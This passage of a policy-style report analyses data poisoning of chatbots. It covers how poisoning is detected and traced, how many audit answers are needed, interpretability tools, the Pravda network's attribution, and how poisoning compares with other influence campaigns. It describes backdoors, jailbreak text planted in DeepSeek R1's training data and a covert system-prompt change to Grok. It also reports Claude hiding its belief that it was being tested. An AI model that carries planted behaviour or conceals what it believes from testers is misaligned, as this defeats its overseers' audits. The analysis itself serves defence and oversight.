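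If chatbots caused 3,000 cases a year in the United States, a figure invented here to illustrate scale, that would be fewer than one for every 100,000 people. Each case could be a catastrophe for a family, and a sudden increase would strain psychiatric hospitals, which have little spare room. But the patients would live in different places, fall ill at different times and have different delusions. One man might believe he has discovered faster-than-light travel, another that his chatbot is conscious, and a third that his relatives are spying on him. They would have no shared fear to make them all act at once, as people do in a bank run.

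## Detecting poisoning and tracing who did it

The last condition is that the operation goes unnoticed long enough to cause widespread harm. The developer's staff have the first chance to notice it, before and after training. Outside researchers, users and doctors can notice it once the assistant is public. But recognizing a false answer is much easier than proving that someone planted it, and identifying who did is harder still.

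### Filters and records of origin

A filter can stop an attack without anyone learning that it happened. Olmo 3's filtering rules removed most of the web pages, along with any text planted on them.

Even a filter built to detect poison may not reveal an attack. Olmo 3's training mix drew on 3.87 billion documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, and a filter caught all 250 but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 clean documents, it would flag about 3.9 million documents. Roughly one in 15,500 of those would be poisoned. The developer could discard them all with little loss, but nobody could read that many to find out whether there had been an attack.

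Real filters are less accurate than that. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret tampering with AI models, warns that many filters work well in controlled tests but remove too much good text to be practical on trillions of tokens. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering alone did not reliably keep poison out of post-training data. It also found that audits of the finished model caught the poison only sometimes, and less often when it involved a backdoor.

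Records of where training data came from help developers investigate poisoning after it happens, though they don't prevent it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers log the address and date of every web page they use, every change they make to the text, and which model wrote any machine-generated examples. A developer that discovers a strange claim in its model could then search the training data for the claim and see when and where it came in. Banerjee and Aarne consider searching for the source of a known behavior more manageable than looking for poison of an unknown kind.

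A web address identifies a page but not the person who wrote it. It may not even identify the original page, because the copy that developers keep when they remove duplicates could come from a site that innocently reprinted the text.

### Testing the finished model

After training, the developer can ask the model questions and compare its answers with those of an earlier or cleaner version. How many answers this takes depends on the size of the change. If one version gives a particular answer with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, the number needed from each version is approximately

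n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent when the versions don't differ. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. A tester needs about 4,400 answers from each model to tell one that prefers a brand 50 percent of the time from one that prefers it 53 percent of the time.

| Preference in the clean version | Preference in the changed version | Answers needed from each version |
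|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | About 39,000 |
| 50% | 53% | About 4,400 |
| 50% | 60% | About 385 |
| 50% | 70% | About 90 |

Post-training weakens a planted bias but also makes what remains harder to detect. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues poisoned, the preference for the planted brand rose by 19 points during pretraining, and detecting that shift would take about 100 answers. After post-training only 2.6 points were left, and detecting a shift that small from a starting point of 50 percent would take nearly 6,000 answers.

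A company can generate 4,400 answers cheaply, but knowing what to ask about is difficult. If it tested 1,000 subjects by the 5 percent rule, it would get about 50 false alarms from a clean model. To keep the risk of any false alarm near 5 percent, it would need a stricter rule and about 13,300 answers on each subject, or 13.3 million from each version.

They would also need a clean version of the model for comparison. Successive models differ in their data and post-training, so a legitimate change could easily move a preference by 3 points. Planted pages can also stay online for years. If the older model was trained on them too, both versions will have the same bias and comparing them won't reveal it.

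Standard tests of ability are even less useful, having missed both the backdoors and the medical misinformation described earlier. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing repeatedly during training, which would at least show roughly when a behavior first appeared. They also want developers to check that the running model's digital fingerprint matches that of the approved model. This would reveal if an insider swapped the model after approval, but it wouldn't detect poison from the web, because the approved model would contain it too.

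### Looking inside the model

Developers can also inspect the calculations a model performs as it answers. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this can often reveal backdoors that questioning the model does not, although an attacker could design a backdoor to resist inspection, and thoroughly searching a very large model is expensive.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns this internal activity into text. One language model writes a description of the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The researchers train both models to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to contain real information about what was happening inside the model being studied.

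Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than agents with other methods, and could succeed without seeing the training data. That would help in a poisoning case, because the poisoned documents may be impossible to find. But the tool's training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings by other means.

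Anthropic said in December 2026 that tools of this kind support the monitors it runs on its models but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company is working on them anyway because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers may learn less from reading what a model writes.

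Tools that inspect a model's internal activity may work better at detecting hidden goals than false facts. When a model has a hidden goal, its internal activity differs from its answers, and an inspector can look for that difference. But if a model has learned a false date or a wrong cause for a power cut, its internal activity may match its answer, so the inspector would still have to check the answer against the facts.

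### What outsiders can notice

Anyone can question an assistant once it is public. Outside researchers have already found broad slants this way, and Waight and colleagues needed only nine people to compare chatbots' answers in Chinese and English.

Outsiders can detect problems with retrieval most easily because they can check the links, as Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did when they traced Latvian voters' exposure mainly to retrieval habits. A falsehood learned in training comes with no links. If a chatbot still repeats a claim with web search turned off, a test someone could have run with bixonimania, that shows only that the model learned the claim somewhere. An outside auditor can't see the training data, and an honest mistake looks the same as a planted one.

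Audits also cover only the subjects and languages that someone thought to test. An audit of the Latvian election in Latvian alone would have missed the much higher rate of hostile sources in Russian.

Users can find problems that auditors miss because they ask about far more subjects. They are good at noticing a change in an assistant's manner. After users complained about a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI withdrew it within days of its release. But users are much worse at noticing plausible falsehoods, since people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know. A delusional user may not complain, and may even give the conversation a thumbs-up.

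Doctors might notice psychological harm that users don't report, but a single hospital sees too few cases to detect a change quickly. Vanderbilt's 28 chatbot-linked cases work out to roughly two every three months. If a poisoned assistant doubled that rate, the hospital could expect about four. But even at the normal rate, it would see four or more in about one three-month period in six, assuming that cases arrive independently. Hospitals would have to combine their records to notice sooner, and their doctors would have to ask patients about chatbots. Even a clear increase wouldn't show whether the cause was an attack, a badly designed update or a growing number of users.

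### Reach against concealment

Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because developers can find it fairly easily with standard tests. They think the same tests are unlikely to find even a basic backdoor. This is because a change that most users see will also reach the developer's testers, so an attacker can hide it from testers only by limiting it to few users.

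A simple calculation shows how strongly reach works against an attacker. Let s be the chance that an altered answer leads to a complaint that someone investigates. If s is the same for every answer, then on average

altered answers up to the first useful complaint = 1 / s

If each altered answer had a one in 100,000 chance of triggering an investigation, a figure invented for illustration, an attacker could expect to deliver 100,000 altered answers before one began. That would take about four hours for a campaign that altered 4 million answers a week, and about 96 years for a backdoor that altered 20 a week. A campaign with wider reach would be investigated sooner, but it would not be expected to affect more people before then.

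The number does increase if the falsehood is hard to recognize. Gibberish would have a high s, and a believable error about an obscure law would have a very low one. The number also increases if the developer is slow to act, because the altered answers continue until someone fixes the model. An attacker could even achieve both wide reach and good concealment by making each change tiny, such as a slight slant in every answer about a country. No single answer would look wrong, and only a comparison of thousands would reveal the slant.

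Such a small change has only a small effect. The mild arguments in Velez and colleagues' eight-week study barely moved opinions, yet users still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased. People notice a stronger slant more, and about half of those who used Fisher and colleagues' biased models noticed the bias.

An operation meant to cause panic is the hardest kind to hide, and people would very likely notice it, because it would need to give alarming answers to many users at about the same time. People who believe their bank is failing are likely to call the bank, tell their relatives and look at the news. The falsehood might still do damage before anyone corrected it. The accusation against James Talarico, for example, spread within a day.

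### How France traced the Pravda network

Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation, to a stated degree of confidence. Investigators have to find the planted text, link it to accounts or servers, link those to an organization, and show what the organization intended. An investigator who is 90 percent sure of each of these four steps, assuming the earlier ones are right, is only about 66 percent sure of the whole account.

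France's investigation of the Pravda network is the best-documented example. The first part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat*, published on February 12, 2024, begins with a single website aimed at French readers. The text was easy to find because it was on the open web. At the bottom of each article, the site listed its source, usually a Russian news agency or a Telegram channel.

VIGINUM then linked the site to others. Four websites for other Western countries shared its design, page structure and address on a server in Russia. Forty-one more, mostly named after Ukrainian towns, used an identical icon and neighboring server addresses. VIGINUM concluded with a "high degree of confidence" that these two groups belonged to the same infrastructure. The server addresses also led to 147 older sites for Russian and Ukrainian readers, bringing the total to 193.

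VIGINUM also took translation errors as a sign that the operators were Russian or at least spoke Russian. One article called Catherine Colonna, a former French foreign minister, "The Column", which a translation program might produce from her name in a Russian text. Such errors are weak evidence by themselves, because anyone could copy Russian articles and run them through translation software.

The second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) links the sites to TigerWeb, a web design company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The Internet Archive had kept copies of some of the earliest sites, which showed TigerWeb's logo at the bottom of the pages, next to the Russian words for "development and technical support". Even older copies included an email address belonging to the company's head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. The logo and the address had since disappeared from the live sites. TigerWeb's own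 website also had a page naming one of the network's sites, though the company didn't list news portals among its past projects.

Other researchers reached the same conclusion. DFRLab, a group that investigates online influence operations, reports in *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) that it found the TigerWeb logo on archived pages of two of the sites. This partly repeats the French evidence, but DFRLab also found a review on a Russian ratings website in which one of the news portals described hiring TigerWeb to build its site.

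VIGINUM couldn't establish who was paying. It noticed similarities with Inforos, another network of propaganda sites, which the United States says Russian military intelligence runs. The two had published some of the same material, and both had created few new sites between the end of 2013 and the end of 2018. Shevchenko had also worked for a company under the Russian-controlled regional government. The networks may have slowed down for unrelated reasons, and VIGINUM itself suggests that Shevchenko's job during part of that period could explain the slowdown. VIGINUM offered only a hypothesis, that TigerWeb might be a contractor for an operator it had not yet identified.

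The European Union went further in July 2025, when it added TigerWeb and Shevchenko to the sanctions list in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024). TigerWeb's entry ties the company to policies "attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation" but doesn't name the official or agency that gave the orders.

Intent is the least certain part of the case. VIGINUM thought the main purpose was to present the invasion of Ukraine favorably and discredit Ukraine's leaders, and neither part of its report mentions chatbots. EUvsDisinfo later described the network as a deliberate attempt to change the output of language models. The first sites date from 2013, nearly a decade before ChatGPT, so influencing chatbots can't have been the original purpose.

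The five sites for Western countries published 152,464 articles between late June and mid-September 2023, but in November they received only about 31,000 visits each. If they kept publishing at the same rate, that is roughly three visits per article. Such low traffic could have been a clue that the operators weren't seeking human readers. But it would also fit a contractor whose client paid by the article and never checked the audience, and VIGINUM found that the sites were trying to rank high in ordinary search results.

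### Why a poisoned model is harder to trace

VIGINUM could start its investigation from a website's address, design and server, while someone investigating a poisoned model would have to start from a false answer. The model's weights don't show which training documents led to that answer, and methods for tracing a behavior back to particular training examples are still immature. Only the developer could search the training data, and the search might return thousands of pages containing the same claim.

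Those pages would often be copies, and tracing them back can lead to the wrong source. On February 3, 2026, twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels spread a story that Ukraine's president had told Belgium's prime minister of a catastrophe at the front. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) traced the story to the website of a local Belgian radio station that usually covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet had reported the call, and it probably never happened. If a chatbot learned the story, an investigator who found its earliest appearance would reach the radio station but still not know who had invented the call.

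Tracing an attack gets harder with time. Even after a new model is released, months may pass before someone notices a false answer. By then the author may have deleted the account, and the hosting company may no longer have its records. Archives can replace some of the lost evidence, as they did in the TigerWeb case. But TigerWeb had put its own logo on the pages, which an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would be unlikely to do.

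Many people with no connection to a hostile state also try to put false material into chatbots. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes an activist project that asks website owners to feed damaging data to AI companies' crawlers. The organizers call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they want to "inflict damage" on it. A source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that some of them work for major American AI companies. It isn't clear how many websites have joined, or whether developers filter the material out.

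Others seem to do it partly for fun. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group that started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June after a bite from his vice president, and the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated the death as fact for a time. Retrieval is a more likely explanation than AdNews' account, in which the summary's model absorbed the story, because the false answer concerned an event only weeks old and DuckDuckGo appears to have corrected it without waiting for a new model. Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against the group because the posts were clearly satire.

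Marketers have a more ordinary motive. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) found that companies selling peptides, a fashionable type of health product, were flooding a discussion group to influence what chatbots recommend. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University in Australia, told AdNews that the same activity might be "poisoning" or "a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective.

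A false claim that suits a foreign government is poor evidence that the government planted it, because many others could have done so. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing data poisoning as both a protest and a security concern. A hostile intelligence service could hide among the protesters or secretly join their projects.

Sometimes the person who poisoned a model admits it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text online that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, where it helped users get around the model's safeguards. Their source is an article that Pliny helped to write. A state that poisoned a model would have no reason to announce it, so the known cases probably overrepresent people who wanted credit.

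### Who the law binds

Most of the relevant legal duties fall on the developer. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models against attack and report serious incidents. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours, starting January 1, 2027.

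These rules may not cover a poisoning attack that only changes what people believe. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health and major disruption of critical infrastructure. A poisoned assistant that made users psychotic might qualify if someone could show that it was the cause, but one that gave a wrong explanation for last winter's power cuts probably would not. California's definition also focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Reporting deadlines also don't help until the developer has noticed an incident.

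It makes sense to put these duties on the developer, even though it was the one attacked, because only the developer can search the training data, test earlier versions and withdraw the model. It can do all three without knowing who the attacker was. The AI Act applies to those who supply or use AI systems, so it doesn't cover someone who only publishes a false web page for a crawler to find.

Sanctions target the attacker. The decision that lists TigerWeb freezes the assets of listed companies and people, forbids anyone to provide them with money, and requires member states to keep listed individuals out. It explicitly covers "information manipulation and interference", so it could apply to poisoning as well as to propaganda for human readers. But the Council of the EU must agree unanimously on each name and give its reasons, so someone must trace the operation first. The conduct must also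 be attributable to the Russian government, which would exclude the Reddit group and the peptide sellers.

The sanctions didn't stop the Pravda network either. In April 2026, nine months after the listing, DFRLab found that it was still translating Russian state media into more than 80 languages on more than 150 websites, which people in the EU could open freely. Freezing assets has little effect on a company in Crimea that may keep no money in Europe. Blocking the websites would do more, but each member state handles that itself, and DFRLab found that member states don't always act on EU decisions.

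## Cheaper and more direct ways to influence a population

Instead of poisoning a chatbot's training data, a government that wants to influence a foreign public can post on social media, pay commentators whom people already follow, or take control of an AI assistant. Governments have used the first two methods for years, and researchers, prosecutors and journalists have documented some of these campaigns' costs and reach.

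### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

Before the 2016 American presidential election, a Russian company called the Internet Research Agency ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. US prosecutors said in a 2018 indictment that the monthly budget of the wider project, which also targeted Russians and people in other countries, had passed $1.25 million by September 2016.

Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored material over two years. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that the agency's posts could have reached 32 million American Twitter users in the eight months before the election. If the project had spent $1.25 million a month over that period, the total would have been $10 million, or about 31 cents for each of those users.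 The real cost of reaching them was lower, since the budget also paid for the project's other work.

Eady and colleagues then examined who saw the posts and whether those people changed their minds. They had surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and collected the posts that appeared in each person's feed. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of all exposures to the Russian accounts. Self-described strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents, so the agency mostly reached people who probably favored Donald Trump already.

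The Russian posts also had a lot of competition. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 of them a day, along with 106 posts from national news organizations and 35 from politicians. The Russian share of this political material was

4 / (4 + 106 + 35) ≈ 0.028

or less than 3 percent.

The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their vote. They estimated that exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. They could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for all but one of 18 measures of political attitudes.

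That rules out a large effect but not a small one. The hidden arguments in Velez and colleagues' eight-week chatbot study shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is too small for this test to detect. Another limitation is that exposure was concentrated in 1 percent of the sample, or about 15 people. Eady and colleagues warn that the results might have been different if other kinds of users had seen the posts. Their study also wasn't an experiment, and it covered only Twitter, not Facebook or the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked.

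Publicity about a campaign can also do damage. Eady and colleagues caution that the Russian effort may have reduced Americans' faith in their elections even if its posts persuaded nobody. Similarly, a widely believed report that someone had poisoned chatbots might make people distrust their accurate answers, whether or not the poisoning had worked.

### Doppelganger and Tenet Media

Researchers gave the name Doppelganger to a Russian campaign that came to light in 2022. Its operators built websites that imitated real newspapers, filled them with pro-Russian articles and promoted them through fake accounts. The US Treasury sanctioned the network in March 2024, according to a news report carried by Vulners. The operators also used OpenAI's models to translate articles, write headlines and produce comments in five languages, according to the same report. Engadget's *US charges Russian state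 media employees over a social media influence scheme* reports that American authorities seized 32 fake news sites in September 2024.

AI made the campaign's material cheaper to produce but didn't attract readers. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* lists Doppelganger among operations that rely heavily on mass-produced content and get minimal engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company's services had not significantly increased the audience of the campaigns it had stopped. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, told NPR in a story carried by LAist that the main difficulty is still getting content in front of people in a way that seems credible. OpenAI benefits from saying that its tools made little difference, but Graphika's engagement figures are consistent with that.

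An operation can solve the distribution problem by paying people who already have an audience. American prosecutors allege that RT, a Russian state broadcaster, did this after Western countries banned it or distributors dropped it in 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company* describes payments of about $9.7 million to a Tennessee company between October 2023 and August 2024. The company, Tenet Media, published nearly 2,000 videos, which got more than 16 million views on YouTube. That comes to about 61 cents per YouTube view, though the videos also appeared on other platforms.

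Most of the money went to well-known American commentators. Byline Times (2024) puts the creators' share at $8.7 million. CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* reports that one contract paid $400,000 a month for four videos a week, plus a $100,000 signing bonus, and another paid $100,000 per video. One of Tenet's founders warned that advertising and sponsors would hardly cover such fees, but the supposed investor's representative told the founder to go ahead.

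The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva* (2024), alleges that the founders and the RT employees deceived two of the commentators about who was paying. The supposed investor was a fictitious banker called Eduard Grigoriann. When one commentator asked for more information about him, he received a fabricated one-page career summary. The two RT employees are presumed innocent unless convicted, and both were at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

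RT had less control over the message than its spending suggests. After the March 2024 attack on a Moscow music venue, one of the employees asked a founder to blame Ukraine and the United States. But prosecutors acknowledge that the videos did not all express the same views, and RT could hardly have given scripts to commentators who didn't know they were working for it. Consistency may not have mattered much to RT. The indictment quotes an RT journalist who said his editor told him "Anything that causes chaos is RT's line" when talking about Britain's exit from the European Union.

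No one has published a measurement of what Tenet's viewers came to believe. The commentators already had large audiences, so many viewers might have heard similar opinions from them without Russian money. YouTube removed Tenet's channel the day after the indictment became public, according to Reuters' *YouTube terminating Tenet Media channel after US indictment*. In The Tyee (2026), a podcaster who follows right-wing media in the United States describes the commentators' brands as still growing, so exposure ended the company, but the commentators kept the audience RT had paid to reach.

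### The American campaign against a Chinese vaccine

Democracies run covert campaigns too. In spring 2020, the US military began a secret effort to discredit Chinese medical aid in the Philippines, including the Sinovac vaccine, which later became the first COVID-19 vaccine available there. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) identified at least 300 Twitter (now X) accounts that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. They posed as Filipinos and told people not to trust China's masks, test kits or vaccine. Other military accounts told Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that the vaccine contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac denied.

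The campaign was partly a response to false Chinese claims that an American soldier might have brought the virus to Wuhan. A senior officer involved told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." At least six senior State Department officials objected that a health crisis was the wrong time for psychological operations.

The campaign's effect is unknown. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total, but Reuters couldn't establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Rodrigo Duterte was threatening to jail people who refused. The low vaccination rate is weak evidence that the campaign worked, because the first Sinovac doses had become available only in March and a scare over a dengue vaccine a few years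 earlier had already made many Filipinos wary.

The potential harm was nevertheless more serious than a mistaken political opinion. An influence operation that persuades people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic can cause deaths without causing panic. Health experts also told Reuters that doubts about one vaccine often spread to others.

Facebook's staff easily identified the military's fake accounts and warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020. The campaign continued until mid-2021, some months after the White House ordered it to stop, and the public didn't learn of its anti-vaccine messages until Reuters reported them in 2024. Pentagon auditors blamed the contractor, General Dynamics IT, for sloppy concealment. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing secret influence services. That figure covers later work, so it doesn't show what the vaccine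 campaign cost. According to The Express Tribune, the Pentagon later admitted "missteps" to the Philippine government and called the campaign "misaligned with our priorities".

### Front organizations that used ChatGPT

In 2026 OpenAI exposed two Russian operations built around organizations that looked independent. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a group of experts in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 had come from elsewhere on the internet. One article about migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

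The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts advertising the institute, and most of these got few views. Some Telegram channels connected to the operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of the third category on the Breakout Scale, which has six levels and rates how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, considers the operation's reach less notable than the credible-looking institution it built and used AI to promote in several languages. She also cites Meta's finding that the operators tried to place invented research papers on genuine academic websites. Invented papers also got the made-up disease bixonimania into chatbots' answers, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests the institute was trying to influence chatbots.

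The second Russian operation got much further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, covers it alongside an Iranian one. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Russians appear to have controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research group studying Indian communities in Latin America. It employed local people who did much of the research and apparently had no idea who was behind it. The Russians mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They used ChatGPT to create some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and a few of the resulting claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

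In the best-documented case, the operators emailed schools in Peru in May 2026, posing as Lima's education authority, according to their internal reports. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian news outlet covered one such event. A Polish outlet then covered it too, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

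The school event did take place, so checking whether it happened would not have exposed the deception, which concerned who had requested it. OpenAI put the operation in the fifth category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a story spreads but not how many people believe it. The rating was the highest OpenAI had given any campaign, and it gave it because a political figure had responded in public. OpenAI also found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports of what they achieved are unreliable. Even in the Peruvian case, the documented result is one politician's proposal.

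The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and their emails to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, they placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. That is fewer than seven a month, whereas the Pravda network publishes millions of articles a year. The operators also posted batches of comments on social media, but hardly anyone responded.

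OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, among these, campaigns that get material into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. The KGB likewise started the AIDS story in an Indian newspaper. OpenAI's cases may not be typical, because it can see only operators who use its products. More careful ones could run a downloaded model on their own computers.

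### Direct control of an assistant

A company that runs an assistant can change the assistant's answers without planting anything on the web, and a government can tell companies under its jurisdiction what those answers may contain. China does this openly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity.

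The effects can reach other countries through the models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reported that several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. The center ran downloaded copies on its own computers, so the slant was in the models and not just in a filter on DeepSeek's app. An American government agency has an interest in such a result, but Waight and colleagues found a related pattern in commercial chatbots, whose answers were more favorable to China in Chinese than in English.

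These findings don't show how much of the slant came from official rules, since a model trained on censored Chinese news would probably have some of it even if no official had ever contacted the developer. They also don't show that the answers changed anyone's opinions.

A state has the most power over an assistant's users when they have few alternatives. At home, a government can censor domestic assistants and restrict foreign ones. People abroad can choose another chatbot, and many already expect a Chinese one to avoid certain subjects. Direct control of an assistant is therefore better suited to managing a state's own population than to destabilizing another country's, unless the assistant becomes popular there.

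An insider can reach the users of an assistant that the state doesn't control. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into X, started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions an assistant receives before each conversation. According to xAI, the change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and bypassed the usual review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks on changes to them, and have staff monitor the assistant's answers at all hours.

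xAI didn't name the person responsible or link the change to a government, so the case says nothing about whether states do this. It does show how little work it takes. Whoever made the change didn't have to train a model or publish any web pages, and the new instructions took effect almost at once. Users noticed the same day, mainly because Grok raised the subject with people who had asked about something else. Instructions that affected only relevant questions would have been harder to spot. Published prompts help outsiders only if the assistant is really running the published version, and they wouldn't reveal a change that an insider made to the model's weights.

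### The methods compared

The table puts these methods next to the ones described earlier. "Unknown" means that there is no good public evidence.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Control over the message | Reach | Evidence of effect on people | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Unknown | Months or longer, until a new model comes out | Weak, because filters and post-training can remove or change it | Unknown; in principle, everyone who raises the subject | Unknown | Low for a rare trigger, higher for a change that many users see |
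| Web pages for chatbots to find | Unknown | As little as a day | Partial, because the chatbot may ignore or dispute the page | People who ask while the page is in the search results | Unknown; researchers have measured answers, not beliefs | High, because the pages are public |
| Online campaigns | $1.25 million a month for the Internet Research Agency's wider project; $9.7 million for Tenet Media | Hours for a post, months for a front organization | Strong over fake accounts, weaker over hired commentators | Up to 126 million Facebook users for Russian material around the 2016 election, by Facebook's estimate | No measurable change in attitudes or votes on Twitter in 2016; otherwise mostly unknown | High, though the public may learn of it years later |
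| A controlled assistant | Unknown | Almost none for new instructions, longer for retraining | Strong | Everyone who uses that assistant | Very small in the eight-week study of hidden persuasion | High if crude, unknown if subtle |
| Wartime broadcasting | Unknown | Almost none once a station is running | Strong | Listeners within range | An estimated 10 percent of participants in the Rwandan genocide | Usually not secret |

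Poisoning is slow and hard to control, so it is a poor way to spread a false story during a crisis. Its effects might last longer than those of a social media post, and it would be harder to trace to its author. Those advantages matter more for slowly and deniably changing how people see a country or a company than for causing a panic.

The costs are hard to compare because the known budgets cover very different things. Publishing a few hundred web pages is cheaper than paying a commentator $100,000 per video. But nobody knows how many pages it would take to change a commercial assistant's answers on a familiar subject, so the cost of a successful poisoning attack is unknown. The Rwandan radio station in the last row also had the support of armed militias, which no online campaign in the table had.

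A group without money, staff or access to an AI company might still try poisoning, since it would lose little if the attempt failed. The pages it published to poison training could also reach human readers and chatbots that search the web. A government that already controls a popular assistant has much less reason to try.

### Why assistants may have more influence than social media

The weak results of social media campaigns may be a poor guide to what a poisoned or controlled assistant could do. Two of Eady and colleagues' reasons for doubting the Russian campaign's influence don't apply to an assistant. Russian posts made up a tiny part of users' feeds, but someone who asks a chatbot a question may read nothing else on the subject. The Russian posts also mostly reached strong Republicans, whereas people of all political views ask chatbots for information.

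People also approach a chatbot differently from a stranger's tweet, which they didn't ask for. They ask the chatbot about something they care about, often just before a decision, and it can respond to their doubts. If they trust it because it was right about a recipe and a tax form, they have little reason to suspect its account of a bank's finances.

Conversations with chatbots are also private. Other users can dispute a false post on X, and researchers can collect it, whereas usually only the user and the company see what a chatbot writes. A falsehood could reach millions of people one at a time without a public argument. Because people return to the same assistant every day, the assistant would also have many chances to repeat the claim.

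The persuasion experiments support this argument. In the study by Velez and colleagues, a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 for nearly every attitude they measured. The comparison is rough, because few Americans have firm views on basic income, while most had firm views on the issues of the 2016 election. Still, it suggests that a conversation can shift opinions in a way that scattered posts can't.

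The same study is also the best evidence on the other side, because eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a private assistant barely changed its users' opinions. But Velez and colleagues didn't test what happens when people ask a trusted assistant for a fact and get a false one, which is where a poisoned assistant would have the best chance of influencing them.

If assistants turn out to be unusually persuasive, those who can decide what an assistant writes would gain the most: the company, the government that regulates it and insiders with access. Someone who plants text on the web would benefit from the same trust but couldn't control the answers. We therefore can't judge from past social media campaigns how dangerous an assistant controlled in this way would be, though those campaigns do show that reaching millions of people is much easier than changing their minds.

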